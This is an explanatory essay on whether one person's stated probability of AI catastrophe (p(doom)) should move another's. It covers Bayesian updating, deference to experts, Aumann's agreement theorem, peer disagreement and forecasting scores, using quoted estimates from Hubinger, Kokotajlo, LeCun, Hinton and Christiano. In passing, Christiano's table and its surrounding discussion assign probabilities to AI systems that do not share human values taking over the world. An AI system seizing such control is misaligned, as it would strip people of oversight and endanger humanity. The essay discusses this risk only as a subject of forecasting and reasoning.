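# Should one person's probability of AI catastrophe persuade another?

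## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe reports

The term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is an informal name for a person's credence that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. AI researchers, executives and forecasters have shared theirs for years, first on internet forums and more recently in newspapers and television interviews. The numbers cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%, and a reader with no settled view has to decide what, if anything, to do with them.

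Recent estimates differ widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Two months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on governance at OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, gave a 70% chance that everyone ends up dead or close to it. That figure is second-hand, from gcoleman86's *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy Percent*. De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2 October 2026) reports that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told Fortune that extinction by AI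 did not worry him at all. The article gives no percentage from him, but Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at below 0.01%.

Kokotajlo's probability of AI catastrophe is at least 7,000 times LeCun's. Both men have inside knowledge of the field, so it is unclear what an outsider can learn from either number.

### Credences, odds and evidence

Before taking in a given body of evidence a person already holds some credence, the prior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines the two:

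new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 20% chance that the roof leaks. A damp patch then appears on the ceiling, which is three times as likely if the roof leaks as if it doesn't. The homeowner's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. A neighbour who started at 1% and sees the same patch ends up at about 3%. Neither has made a mistake, and they disagree because they started with different probabilities.

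A person's p(doom), their stated probability of AI catastrophe, combines their prior odds with the strength of the evidence they have seen since, and the listener isn't told either. Suppose a pessimist once put AI catastrophe at 96% (odds of 24 to 1), then studied the technical work and came down to 80% (odds of 4 to 1). The odds fell by a factor of six, so what the pessimist learned was six times as probable if things go well as if they go badly. An optimist who went from 2% to 11% learned something about as strong in the opposite direction. Anyone who hears only "80%" and "11%" will think the pessimist found bad news, although what the pessimist learned was reassuring.

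So a reader who wants evidence learns more from what changed the speaker's probability, and by how much, than from the final number. This may be hard to learn, because few people can say what they thought about AI before they had heard anything about it, and a prior is hard to separate from an early impression.

### What kind of probability this is

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of cases in which an event occurs over a long run of similar trials. If 1% of a given model of hard drive fail in their first year, the probability of failure in that year is 1%. Nobody has such a run for AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made this point when a BBC interviewer asked him about Hubinger's estimate, saying that people have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. He called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody really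 knows how to give a sensible one, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raises a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof.

The subjective reading takes a probability to be a degree of belief, and almost everyone who states a p(doom) means it this way. We can measure the belief by the price at which the person would think a bet fair. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so in that case the bet is only a thought experiment.

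Degrees of belief, or credences, still have to obey rules, and the usual argument for the rules is that breaking them exposes a person to guaranteed betting losses. Suppose a person assigns 0.3 to catastrophe and 0.8 to no catastrophe, and at those prices buys a ticket on each that pays one dollar if it happens. The tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses ten cents whatever happens. Credences are coherent if they avoid every guaranteed loss of this sort. Coherent credences sum to 1 over a complete set of exclusive outcomes, and they never make an outcome more probable than a broader one that includes it. A person who gives 10% to extinction by 2036 therefore cannot coherently give 5% to extinction by 2100.

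Coherence requires a person's probabilities to agree with each other, not with the world. Someone who gives 70% to doom and 30% to its absence is coherent, as is someone who gives 0.01% and 99.99%. So is someone who is 70% sure that the Moon will turn green next year and 30% sure that it will stay grey. A reader can use coherence to show that two of a speaker's numbers contradict each other, but not that a single number is wrong. Calibration is a stronger demand. It requires stated probabilities to match frequencies, so that events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and no single event can show whether a forecaster meets it.

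### Which catastrophe, by when, and if what

L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, citing the New York Times, traces the term "p(doom)" to a Boston programmer in 2009. A 2010 comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, used it to warn that an organisation seeking donations to avert doom may be a poor source for estimates of how likely doom is. The term has never had an agreed definition.

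Some speakers mean literal human extinction. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he has in mind "the last human drawing the last breath". Others mean any existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, for instance if AI systems took over the world but left people alive. A person who thinks such a takeover very likely but expects people to survive it could truthfully answer "90%" or "5%", depending on which event they thought the question was about.

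The periods these estimates cover vary as much. Hubinger's covers ten years. In an October 2026 interview with the Guardian, Hinton gave 10 to 20% over the coming decades, according to DoNews' Chinese-language report *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. Grey and Segerie note that many of the people on their list name no period. Hubinger's ">10%" is also a lower bound, so it is compatible with Kokotajlo's 70%.

Such details get lost quickly. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives the period of risk to humanity as "within the next decade", but its bullet-point summary gives it as "this decade", which is less than half as long. L'Express misattributes the 10% to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic employee whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post.

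Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, told a podcast that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai reported the remark under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. To try to clear up the confusion over his views, Christiano published several probabilities in 2023, each for a different event. He defined "takeover" as a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people, and "powerful AI" as systems that make human labour obsolete.

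| Event | Christiano's probability (2023) |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by systems that humans build | 15% |
| – by smarter systems that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
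| – through a takeover | 22% |
| – through extinction without a takeover | 9% |
| – in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |

The parts add up to their totals, so the list passes the simplest test of coherence. Christiano's figure depends heavily on which event is chosen. Grey and Segerie use his broadest figure, 46%, which puts him next to Holden Karnofsky at 50%. If they had used his figure for most humans dying, he would have been at 20%, level with Yoshua Bengio and at the top of Hinton's range. Christiano's ten-year period also starts when powerful AI arrives, while Hubinger's starts in September 2026, so their probabilities are not directly comparable.

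A stated probability of catastrophe also depends on what the speaker expects people to do about the danger. Christiano's figures assume a realistic effort at prevention. In the discussion under his list, he guessed that without such effort the 15% for takeover by human-built systems would be more like 50%, though he conceded that "no effort" is hard to define. Another participant put the chance of disaster above 95% if governance fails, but found the chance of that failure much harder to estimate. Two people can therefore agree about the technology and still report very different numbers because one trusts governments more. Some people give low estimates because they expect humanity to become alarmed and slow down, so a listener who relaxes on hearing such an estimate removes part of the reason for it.

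Christiano gave warnings with his percentages that people rarely repeat when they quote them. He wrote that the figures are best guesses and don't come from a calibrated model. On different days he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% without having learned anything in between. He advised readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure. Only the 15% had much to do with his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that one, still less to the others.

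### The dispute over using the term

L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, with popularising p(doom). The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons for wanting people to stop using it. He argues that a useful probability would be conditional on what people do, and that people with the same number may hold very different models of how AI development will go. Forcing a vague intuition into a figure may also damage the intuition, and most people lack the calibration training that would make their figure meaningful. He also objects that people use the number socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign", as if it were a personal trait rather than a conclusion. He would rather ask what minimum policy a person thinks would be both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

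Other people who share his fear go further and argue that the term "p(doom)" backfires. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and they also find it strange to hear that AI may kill everyone, so a hostile listener can use either as an excuse to dismiss the other. On this view, campaigners against nuclear war and climate change won public attention without asking anyone to accept a personal probability. Another argument is that the number gives false precision. "My p(doom) is 40%" is nearly as vague as "I'm worried about AI", but it sounds exact. A listener who hears the second statement knows to ask more, whereas two people can exchange probabilities at length without noticing that they mean different things.

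Defenders of stated probabilities answer that ordinary words hide at least as much. A safety researcher may call the risk from AI "high", but a climate scientist will also say "high" about warming. Some researchers who seem cheerful reveal, when asked for a figure, that they think everyone will probably die. The host of a debate programme asks his guests for their probability, and he reports that more than a third either give a figure below 10% or above 90% or dispute the question. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated on the programme, Tegmark said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%, and the host thought that this difference accounted for most of their disagreement over policy. The host concedes that a guest's answer may carry only about one bit of information.

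One bit seems about right. The difference between 30% and 70% could easily disappear once two speakers agreed on an event and a date. A gap like the one between Tegmark and Ball might conceivably disappear too, since some people who expect nearly everyone to die still answer "zero" because a few thousand would survive. But Tegmark's and Ball's policies differ in the direction you would expect from their numbers, so their disagreement is unlikely to be only about words. Commenters under the post asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant in his substitute question, and how low the remaining risk would have to be before extinction counted as prevented. The question can't be answered without some such threshold, which is itself a probability.

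### What the speaker is doing with the number

People disagree partly because they use the same sentence to mean different things. Someone who says "My p(doom) is 20%" may simply be reporting a state of mind, as Christiano was when he offered his list. Such a report is true if the speaker is sincere, and no fact about AI could refute it.

A speaker can also offer the same words as testimony, meaning as a reason for others to believe likewise. The listener then has to ask whether the speaker is in a position to know, as well as whether the speaker is sincere. Besides giving a percentage, Hubinger wrote in his post that Anthropic has no plan yet for solving alignment in superintelligent systems. As the company's alignment science lead, he is about as good a witness to that as anyone could find. He may not be as good a witness to the chance of extinction by 2036, which depends on machines that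 have not been built and on rival companies and governments.

Sometimes the number is the conclusion of an argument. A philosopher might list the ways humanity could survive, estimate the chance that each fails given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply those chances together. The philosopher's standing then matters much less, since readers can inspect the premises and put in their own figures.

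A stated probability can also signal which group a person belongs to. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes AI staff introducing themselves, in effect, as under-10% or over-50% people, and questions where the estimates come from. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that people make forecasts for small talk, attention and reputation. The figure can still be sincere, but the speaker's social circle may have influenced it, and a listener cannot tell how much from the figure alone.

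Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, treated Hinton's 10 to 20% as a claim about the world. He objected that it rested on neither science nor research, and was not scientific just because a scientist gave it. Hinton defended the number as advice, replying in an interview reported by DoNews that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and said that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

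Advice can be sound even for someone who rejects the probability behind it. Hinton could persuade a passenger to stay out of the car without persuading them that the chance is 10%. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would certainly prevent a loss of $1,000. Someone who weighs losses by their probability should pay for it whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 0.1%. A person at 1% and a person at 70% should therefore both pay, but someone who agrees with the figure listed for LeCun should not, because that figure is below 0.1%.

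A person can also believe the number without acting on it, because they may accept 10% and have no idea what would lower it. Harford retells a story about a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have helped, because the planners had not considered whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. A legislator choosing between a licensing law and an international treaty has a similar problem, because the choice depends on the chance of catastrophe under each option, which a single p(doom) does not provide.

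## When one person's probability is evidence for another

When an AI researcher says that her probability of catastrophe is 20%, a reader can treat the remark as an observation, much as the homeowner treated the damp patch on the ceiling. He asks how probable it is that she would say 20% if a catastrophe is coming, and how probable it is that she would say so if none is. Her report then has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence:

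likelihood ratio = P(she says 20% | catastrophe) ÷ P(she says 20% | no catastrophe)

The reader multiplies his own odds by this ratio. If she is equally likely to say 20% in either case, the ratio is 1 and his odds should not change. This happens when she only repeats a prior she held before looking at any evidence, however sincerely she holds it.

*Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of work on this problem, traces the approach to papers by Morris in the 1970s. Morris compared consulting an expert to performing an experiment. The expert's probability sums up what she knows, and her listener treats it as one more piece of data. How much he should change his own probability depends on how he thinks her answers vary with the truth. If he thinks she is thoroughly incompetent, his probability barely changes. Often he has little basis for judging her, because nobody has much evidence of how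 well she predicts.

### A worked example

Almost nobody can directly estimate how often a researcher would say 20% in a world headed for catastrophe. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) similarly points out that when you have only just met a professor, you can't have prior opinions about what probabilities they hold. But if the researcher has followed Bayes' rule, the strength of her evidence is her present odds divided by her prior odds.

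Suppose the reader starts at 0.1%, which is odds of 1 to 999. The researcher says 20%, which is odds of 0.25. If she started at 1%, or 1 to 99, then her odds have grown by a factor of 0.25 ÷ (1/99) = 24.75. A reader who trusts her reading of her evidence multiplies his own odds by 24.75 and gets about 0.025, a probability of 2.4%. Other priors give very different results:

| Her probability before her evidence | Likelihood ratio of her evidence | Where the reader ends |
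|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.75 | 2.4% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.025% |

So "20%" can be a reason to worry more, a reason to worry less, or no reason to do either. Even in the top row, the reader stays far below 20% because he started with a lower probability than she did.

The calculation assumes that she weighed her evidence well. If the evidence deserved a ratio of 3 but she gave it 24.75, he should rise only to 0.3%. It also assumes that he doesn't already have the evidence. Suppose her 24.75 comes from two independent findings, each worth about 5, and he read about one of them last year and has already allowed for it. He should then multiply by only 5 and end at about 0.5%.

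Usually he hears only the 20% and has to guess where she started. If he thinks, given her answer, that the three priors in the table are equally likely, he can multiply his odds by roughly the average of the three ratios, 8.7, which raises his probability to just under 0.9%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the possibility that she started at 1%. A reader who thinks that people mostly go into AI safety because they were already worried should give that possibility less weight, and his probability may barely change.

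If one person can explain her evidence in full, another can judge its strength himself and no longer needs her probability. Her probability is most useful when her evidence is hard to convey. Easwaran and colleagues mention chicken-sexers, who (at least in philosophers' accounts) can tell male chicks from female ones but can't explain how. A researcher who has trained language models for years may have impressions of their behavior that are similarly hard to explain, and a probability may be the only way she can share them.

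### Knowing more and reasoning better

In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring to someone. A database expert has more information than you do, as a radiologist who has seen your scan does about your lungs. An analyst expert is better than you at working out what a body of information supports. For example, an accountant may know nothing about your finances beyond the papers you give them, and still judge better than you what tax you owe.

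If a database expert knows everything you know and more, and you have no objection to her reasoning, you can adopt her probability. You can't do this with an analyst expert, because you may know things she doesn't. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls an adviser whose judgment you completely trust a "guru", and says you should believe roughly what you expect she would believe if she had your extra evidence. If that evidence is E, you would adopt her probability of catastrophe given E.

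Even with a database expert, it does not always make sense to adopt her exact number. Easwaran and colleagues describe the kind of case in which it does. Two people share all their information and agree on a probability, then one learns more while the other learns nothing. The one who learned nothing should adopt the other's new probability. In the example above, the reader and the researcher never agreed on a starting point. If they had both started at 1%, he should have adopted her 20%.

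AI researchers are plainly database experts on some questions that bear on catastrophe, meaning that they have information most people lack. Hubinger is a database expert on Anthropic's alignment work, but a diplomat may know more than he does about the prospects for a treaty. Inside knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the gap between LeCun's and Kokotajlo's probabilities, since both of them have it.

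Whether AI researchers are analyst experts on this question is less clear. Someone who is good at designing training methods may not be good at judging what a mix of technical and political evidence implies about the next ten years. A record of accurate forecasts would help show that a researcher has this second skill. Without one, an outsider should probably treat researchers as database experts about the technology and as fairly ordinary reasoners about the rest.

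Suppose an optimist who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% meets a pessimist who puts it at 50%. If the optimist accepts that they started with the same prior probability and that the pessimist has all the optimist's information and more, the optimist should move to 50%. If each has evidence the other lacks, neither can simply adopt the other's probability, and they need some way to combine the two.

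### Multiplying odds

Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule for such cases, which they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". Each person multiplies their own odds by the other person's odds. For probabilities p and q, both people move to

pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This matches Bayes' rule if the listener thinks the speaker's chance of reporting a probability q is proportional to q when the claim is true and to 1 − q when it is false. The speaker is then nine times as likely to say 90% if the claim is true as if it is false, and equally likely to say 50% either way.

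Multiplying the odds is most attractive when people agree. The philosopher David Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident in the same one. Multiplying their odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, raises her confidence to 99.9%. Averaging their probabilities would lower it to 96.5%, even though her colleague agrees with her.

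The rule gives a strange result for the optimist and the pessimist. The pessimist's 50% is odds of 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so both of them end at 1%. The pessimist gives up her view entirely, while the optimist doesn't change his at all. This happens because the rule assumes that someone with no evidence either way would give a probability of 50%.

Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a birthday example. You have no idea when Bob was born, so you give 8 April a probability of 1/365. Alice then tells you that his birthday is either 8 or 9 April, with a 50% chance of each. If you apply the rule to the question "8 April or not?", you stay at 1/365, although Alice has told you almost everything you wanted to know. You can fix this by applying the rule to all 365 days, which you thought equally likely. But we have no such list of equally likely outcomes for the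 future. If you treat "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as equally likely, the default probability of catastrophe is one half, but if you split catastrophe into extinction and permanent dictatorship and treat all three outcomes as equally likely, it becomes two thirds.

A better repair is to choose a different break-even point, meaning the probability that would count as no news. Friends planning a day at a beach where it is sunny 80% of the time should learn nothing from hearing each other say "80%". If b is the break-even point and the speaker reports q, the likelihood ratio of the report becomes

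q(1 − b) ÷ ((1 − q)b)

Setting q to 20% and b to 1% in this formula gives the 24.75 in the worked example. A listener can also use the formula to allow for bias. Easwaran and colleagues describe a basketball fan who always overrates his team, so that "60%" is what he would say on an ordinary night and you learn nothing from hearing it.

If the optimist and the pessimist agree on a break-even point and have independent evidence, the formula brings them to the same number. Which number that is depends almost entirely on the break-even point:

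| What both would have said without their evidence | Where both end |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 1% |

In the top row, the optimist has also found evidence of danger, since he has risen from 0.1% to 1%, and combining his evidence with the pessimist's brings both people to 91%. If they have read the same papers, though, the 91% is unreliable because the calculation counts those papers twice. When they start at 10%, the optimist has found strong evidence of safety and the pessimist has found slightly weaker evidence of danger.

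*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) shows that multiplying two people's probabilities can sometimes combine their evidence. In its coin example, one person has seen 5 heads and another 15, in 40 flips altogether. Multiplying their probabilities for each possible bias of the coin gives the same answer as watching all 40 flips, whereas averaging them produces a curve with two humps. Everybody can agree on the starting probabilities for a coin. But to combine two experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe, such as Kokotajlo's 70% and LeCun's figure, a layperson would have to decide what each expert would have said without any evidence, and that choice could move the answer from near zero to near certainty.

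### Agreeing to disagree

It is odd that people who know each other's probabilities go on disagreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they have quite different information. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, meet this condition.

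The proof starts from the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between them. This fact covers a number of situations the first person could be in, and she would give the event the same probability in each, say 30%, since otherwise her number wouldn't be common knowledge. The event's probability given the fact as a whole must therefore also be 30%. By the same reasoning, the second person's number is the event's probability given that fact. Since they share a prior, this probability is the same for both of them, so their numbers are equal.

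Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally probable at the start. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. Once they exchange numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, a single exchange may not bring them to agreement, because "2/3" could come from one toss or from four. Each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses at first. But if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, the numbers will eventually match.

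Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an example that works like a card game. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the players estimate the probability that it is either 1 or 4. The card is 1, but Ann learns only that it is 1 or 2, and Bob learns only that it isn't 4. Ann's probability is therefore 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and both can work out the other's number. Bob can't rule out card 3, however, and if it were card 3, Ann would not know his number, so the numbers aren't common knowledge. The disagreement ends once they announce their numbers. When Bob says "1/3", both know that the other knows the card isn't 4. When Ann still says "1/2", Bob can rule out card 3, and he moves to 1/2 as well.

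Researchers with very different probabilities of AI catastrophe have known each other's numbers for years and have argued in public, but they still disagree. So at least one condition of the theorem must fail. One possibility is that they don't trust each other's reasoning. Aumann notes that people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and he reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information because it is unpleasant. Both sides make similar accusations about AI, saying that optimists can't face the conclusion that catastrophe is likely or that pessimists have grown attached to it.

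The other possibility is that they have different priors, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Aumann was unsure whether people should have the same prior. He thought that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an indirect way of exchanging information, but not if the differences are innate. Two people who share a prior may still both be wrong, since the theorem shows only that they will agree.

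### Where a prior comes from

A pessimist who has run out of arguments may say that she has a different prior. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that this isn't enough to defend her view, because she also has beliefs about how she came to have that prior. Suppose you are convinced that fleas sing, and then learn that an experimenter gave you this conviction by adjusting your brain. It would seem irrational to keep it. Similarly, if optimism were partly genetic, it might be irrational to be more optimistic than your sister just because you inherited a different gene.

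Hanson turns this into a condition called pre-rationality. Imagine a person before she has any prior at all, who knows only how people come to have them. Her beliefs at that stage are her pre-prior. She then learns which prior she has and which priors everyone else has. Her actual prior for any event should equal what the pre-prior gives after this update:

pre-prior probability of the event, given everyone's priors = her own prior probability of the event

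If she satisfies the condition, she must think that her prior would have been different only if the chances had been different, and that other people's priors add no information once she knows her own. Hanson applies this to two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that their own prior correlates with the size of the universe, and that the other's does so only to the extent that it follows their own. Neither can believe that their priors were equally likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. Ordinary genetics doesn't support this asymmetry, since the same rules of inheritance apply to both astronomers.

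By Hanson's argument, an optimist who traces his 1% to a cheerful temperament would have to claim that he was more likely to be born cheerful if AI was going to be safe. A pessimist who absorbed her 50% from the friends she made at twenty would have to make a similar claim about her friends. The argument doesn't apply to what either has learned since by studying AI systems, because that is evidence, not part of the prior.

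*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a discussion of Hanson's paper, says the argument is "not clearly right" but would be a strong reason to accept common priors if it were. One objection is that all reasoning starts from something the reasoner didn't choose. If you gave up every belief with an accidental origin, including your views about the origins of priors, you would have nothing left to reason from. One could reply that Hanson asks for much less. He allows a prior to depend on tendencies the whole species shares, and objects only to the part that varies by chance from person to person.

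Even if both people accept the argument, it doesn't determine which prior they should share. The optimist can agree with every step and then ask the pessimist to lower their probability to 1%. Hanson also doesn't require people to have the same pre-prior, so two people who disagree about how priors arise may keep different priors.

### Splitting the difference

Much of the dispute about AI is between people who have read the same papers. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In Christensen's best-known example, five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. One works out in his head that each share is $43, but another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. The first should become much less confident in $43, even though he remembers doing the sum carefully.

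On the equal weight view, people should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own whenever they disagree. Elga argues that rejecting this view has an absurd consequence. Suppose an optimist always gives his own conclusion more weight than a peer's. He could then look back over their disagreements, count each one as probably the peer's mistake, and decide that he is the better judge without ever checking who was right.

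Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, thinks that the equal weight view makes rationality too easy. Suppose two people carelessly read the evidence on AI catastrophe and arrive at 50% and 60%, when it supports 2%. If they meet and settle on 55%, the equal weight view seems to count their new belief as reasonable, although they have only learned each other's careless estimates. The view also treats a person who judged the evidence correctly the same as one who didn't. On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, the right response depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. If the evidence supports 2%, someone at 1% should move less than a peer at 50%.

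Defenders of equal weight reply that the person who judged correctly can't tell this by introspection. Both diners feel that they did the sum properly, and if one could cite that feeling as a reason to stand firm, so could the other. This seems right as advice to the two people disagreeing. Kelly's view is even less useful to a reader outside the dispute, because he would have to find out who had read the evidence correctly, and if he could do that he wouldn't need their probabilities.

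Another objection is that the equal weight view would force people to suspend judgment on almost everything that interests them, since clever and well-informed friends disagree about most of it. Elga denies that this follows. The most likely defence is that people rarely count as peers in large disputes. The optimist and the pessimist also disagree about whether present training methods will keep working, whether companies would notice a dangerous system and whether governments would act. Each therefore thinks the other is wrong about many related questions, and has some reason to rate the other's judgment lower. But if so, the equal weight view gives very little guidance in disputes over AI catastrophe.

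The equal weight view also has trouble when people disagree about the view itself. Weatherson points out that if its defenders give equal weight to colleagues who reject it, they have to become unsure of it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a rule that always requires people to compromise can give incoherent advice, because it may require them to move towards a rival rule that gives different instructions for the same case. He concludes that people should compromise on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement. This makes the rule consistent, but the exception looks rather ad hoc.

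Easwaran and colleagues argue that giving two peers' probabilities equal weight requires only that it shouldn't matter who holds which number. If the optimist and the pessimist do count as peers, they can meet that requirement by averaging their probabilities, which puts both of them at 25.5%, or by multiplying their odds, which puts both at 1%.

Averaging has a better case when people have the same evidence but disagree about what it means. Easwaran and colleagues discuss two weather forecasters who have the same data but aren't sure how strongly it supports rain. They suggest that the forecasters should combine their opinions about what the data support, and work out the chance of rain from that. Suppose the shared evidence about AI similarly supports either 1% or 50%, depending on who has read it correctly. The optimist and the pessimist are each 99% sure of their own reading, and neither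 is known to be the better reader. Once they have compared notes, both should think the two readings equally likely, which gives the average, 25.5%. Multiplying suits people who have different evidence. Most researchers who disagree about AI probably differ both in their evidence and in how they read it, so a reader has no rule to apply to their numbers alone.

### Whether the same evidence can support both numbers

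These arguments mostly assume that there is a correct reading of the evidence. Uniqueness is the view that any body of evidence makes only one credence rational. Aumann attributes a similar view to the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence sometimes makes several credences rational.

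The philosopher Roger White argued against permissivism in 2005. Suppose the evidence at a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. White asked why the juror should weigh the evidence rather than take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, and she seems no more likely to reach the truth by deliberating than by taking the pill.

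Permissivists reply that people reason by standards, such as how much to trust simple theories or analogies with the past, and that each person uses the standards she thinks are most likely to lead to the truth. The pill is a bad idea by her own standards, because it may give her a belief that is improbable by those standards. White's supporters can then ask why she trusts her standards if she admits that people who use different ones are equally rational. This objection is very close to Hanson's complaint about priors, and permissivists don't seem to have a fully satisfying answer.

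Another argument for uniqueness is that if all rational people draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, you can adopt a rational person's conclusion without going through her evidence yourself. *Updating on the evidence of others* uses the odds-multiplying rule to criticise this argument. The worked example with the 20% suggests why the argument is weak. If you know a speaker's prior, you can divide it out and learn from her evidence without sharing that prior. The argument is stronger when you don't know her prior, as is usual with p(doom).

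If uniqueness is true and the optimist and the pessimist have the same evidence, at least one of them has misread it. A reader who can't tell which should trust both readings less. If permissivism is true, both may have read it well, but a reader who adopts either person's probability partly adopts that person's standards, and the probability itself is no reason to prefer those standards to his own.

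Permissivism is also easier to believe about small differences than large ones. It seems harmless to say the same evidence could support 15% or 20%. But the optimist's and pessimist's odds differ by a factor of 99, and shared evidence can't reduce that factor if they agree about its strength, since both multiply their odds by the same amount. A finding 100 times as probable if catastrophe is coming would take the optimist from 1% to 50% and the pessimist from 50% to 99%. A finding 1,000 times as probable if AI is safe would take them to 0.001% and 0.1%. Both would then think catastrophe very unlikely, so the difference in their priors would matter much less. No finding about AI so far has been that strong on terms both sides accept.

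## What forecasting records and tournaments show

When a researcher puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20%, a reader usually doesn't know what she would have said without her evidence, so he can't tell whether that evidence raised or lowered her estimate. A forecasting record can remove the need to know this. Suppose a weather forecaster has given a 20% chance of rain on a thousand past days, and it rained on about 200 of them. Someone who knows nothing else about tomorrow's weather can adopt her next 20% without asking what she believed beforehand or how she reads the charts. A good enough record could likewise make an unexplained probability of AI catastrophe worth adopting.

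### Scoring a forecaster

The weather forecaster is calibrated, since her probabilities match the frequencies. But a forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100 and Carla says 20% every day. She is perfectly calibrated, but she can't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Dan says 80% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 16 of those. He says 5% on the other 80, and it rains on 4. He is also calibrated, but his forecasts are far more useful because they show which days are likely to be rainy.

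Scoring rules measure the difference. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give two standard ones, in which f is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

logarithmic score = ln(f), from 0 (best) down to minus infinity

If Dan says 80% and it rains, his Brier score for the day is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If it stays dry, f is 0.2 and he scores 1.28. Over the hundred days, Carla averages 0.32 and Dan averages 0.14. Their average log scores are −0.50 and −0.26, so Dan does better under both rules.

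Under either rule, forecasters do best by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 80% and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.32. Saying 60% or 100% instead would give an expected score of 0.40, which is worse.

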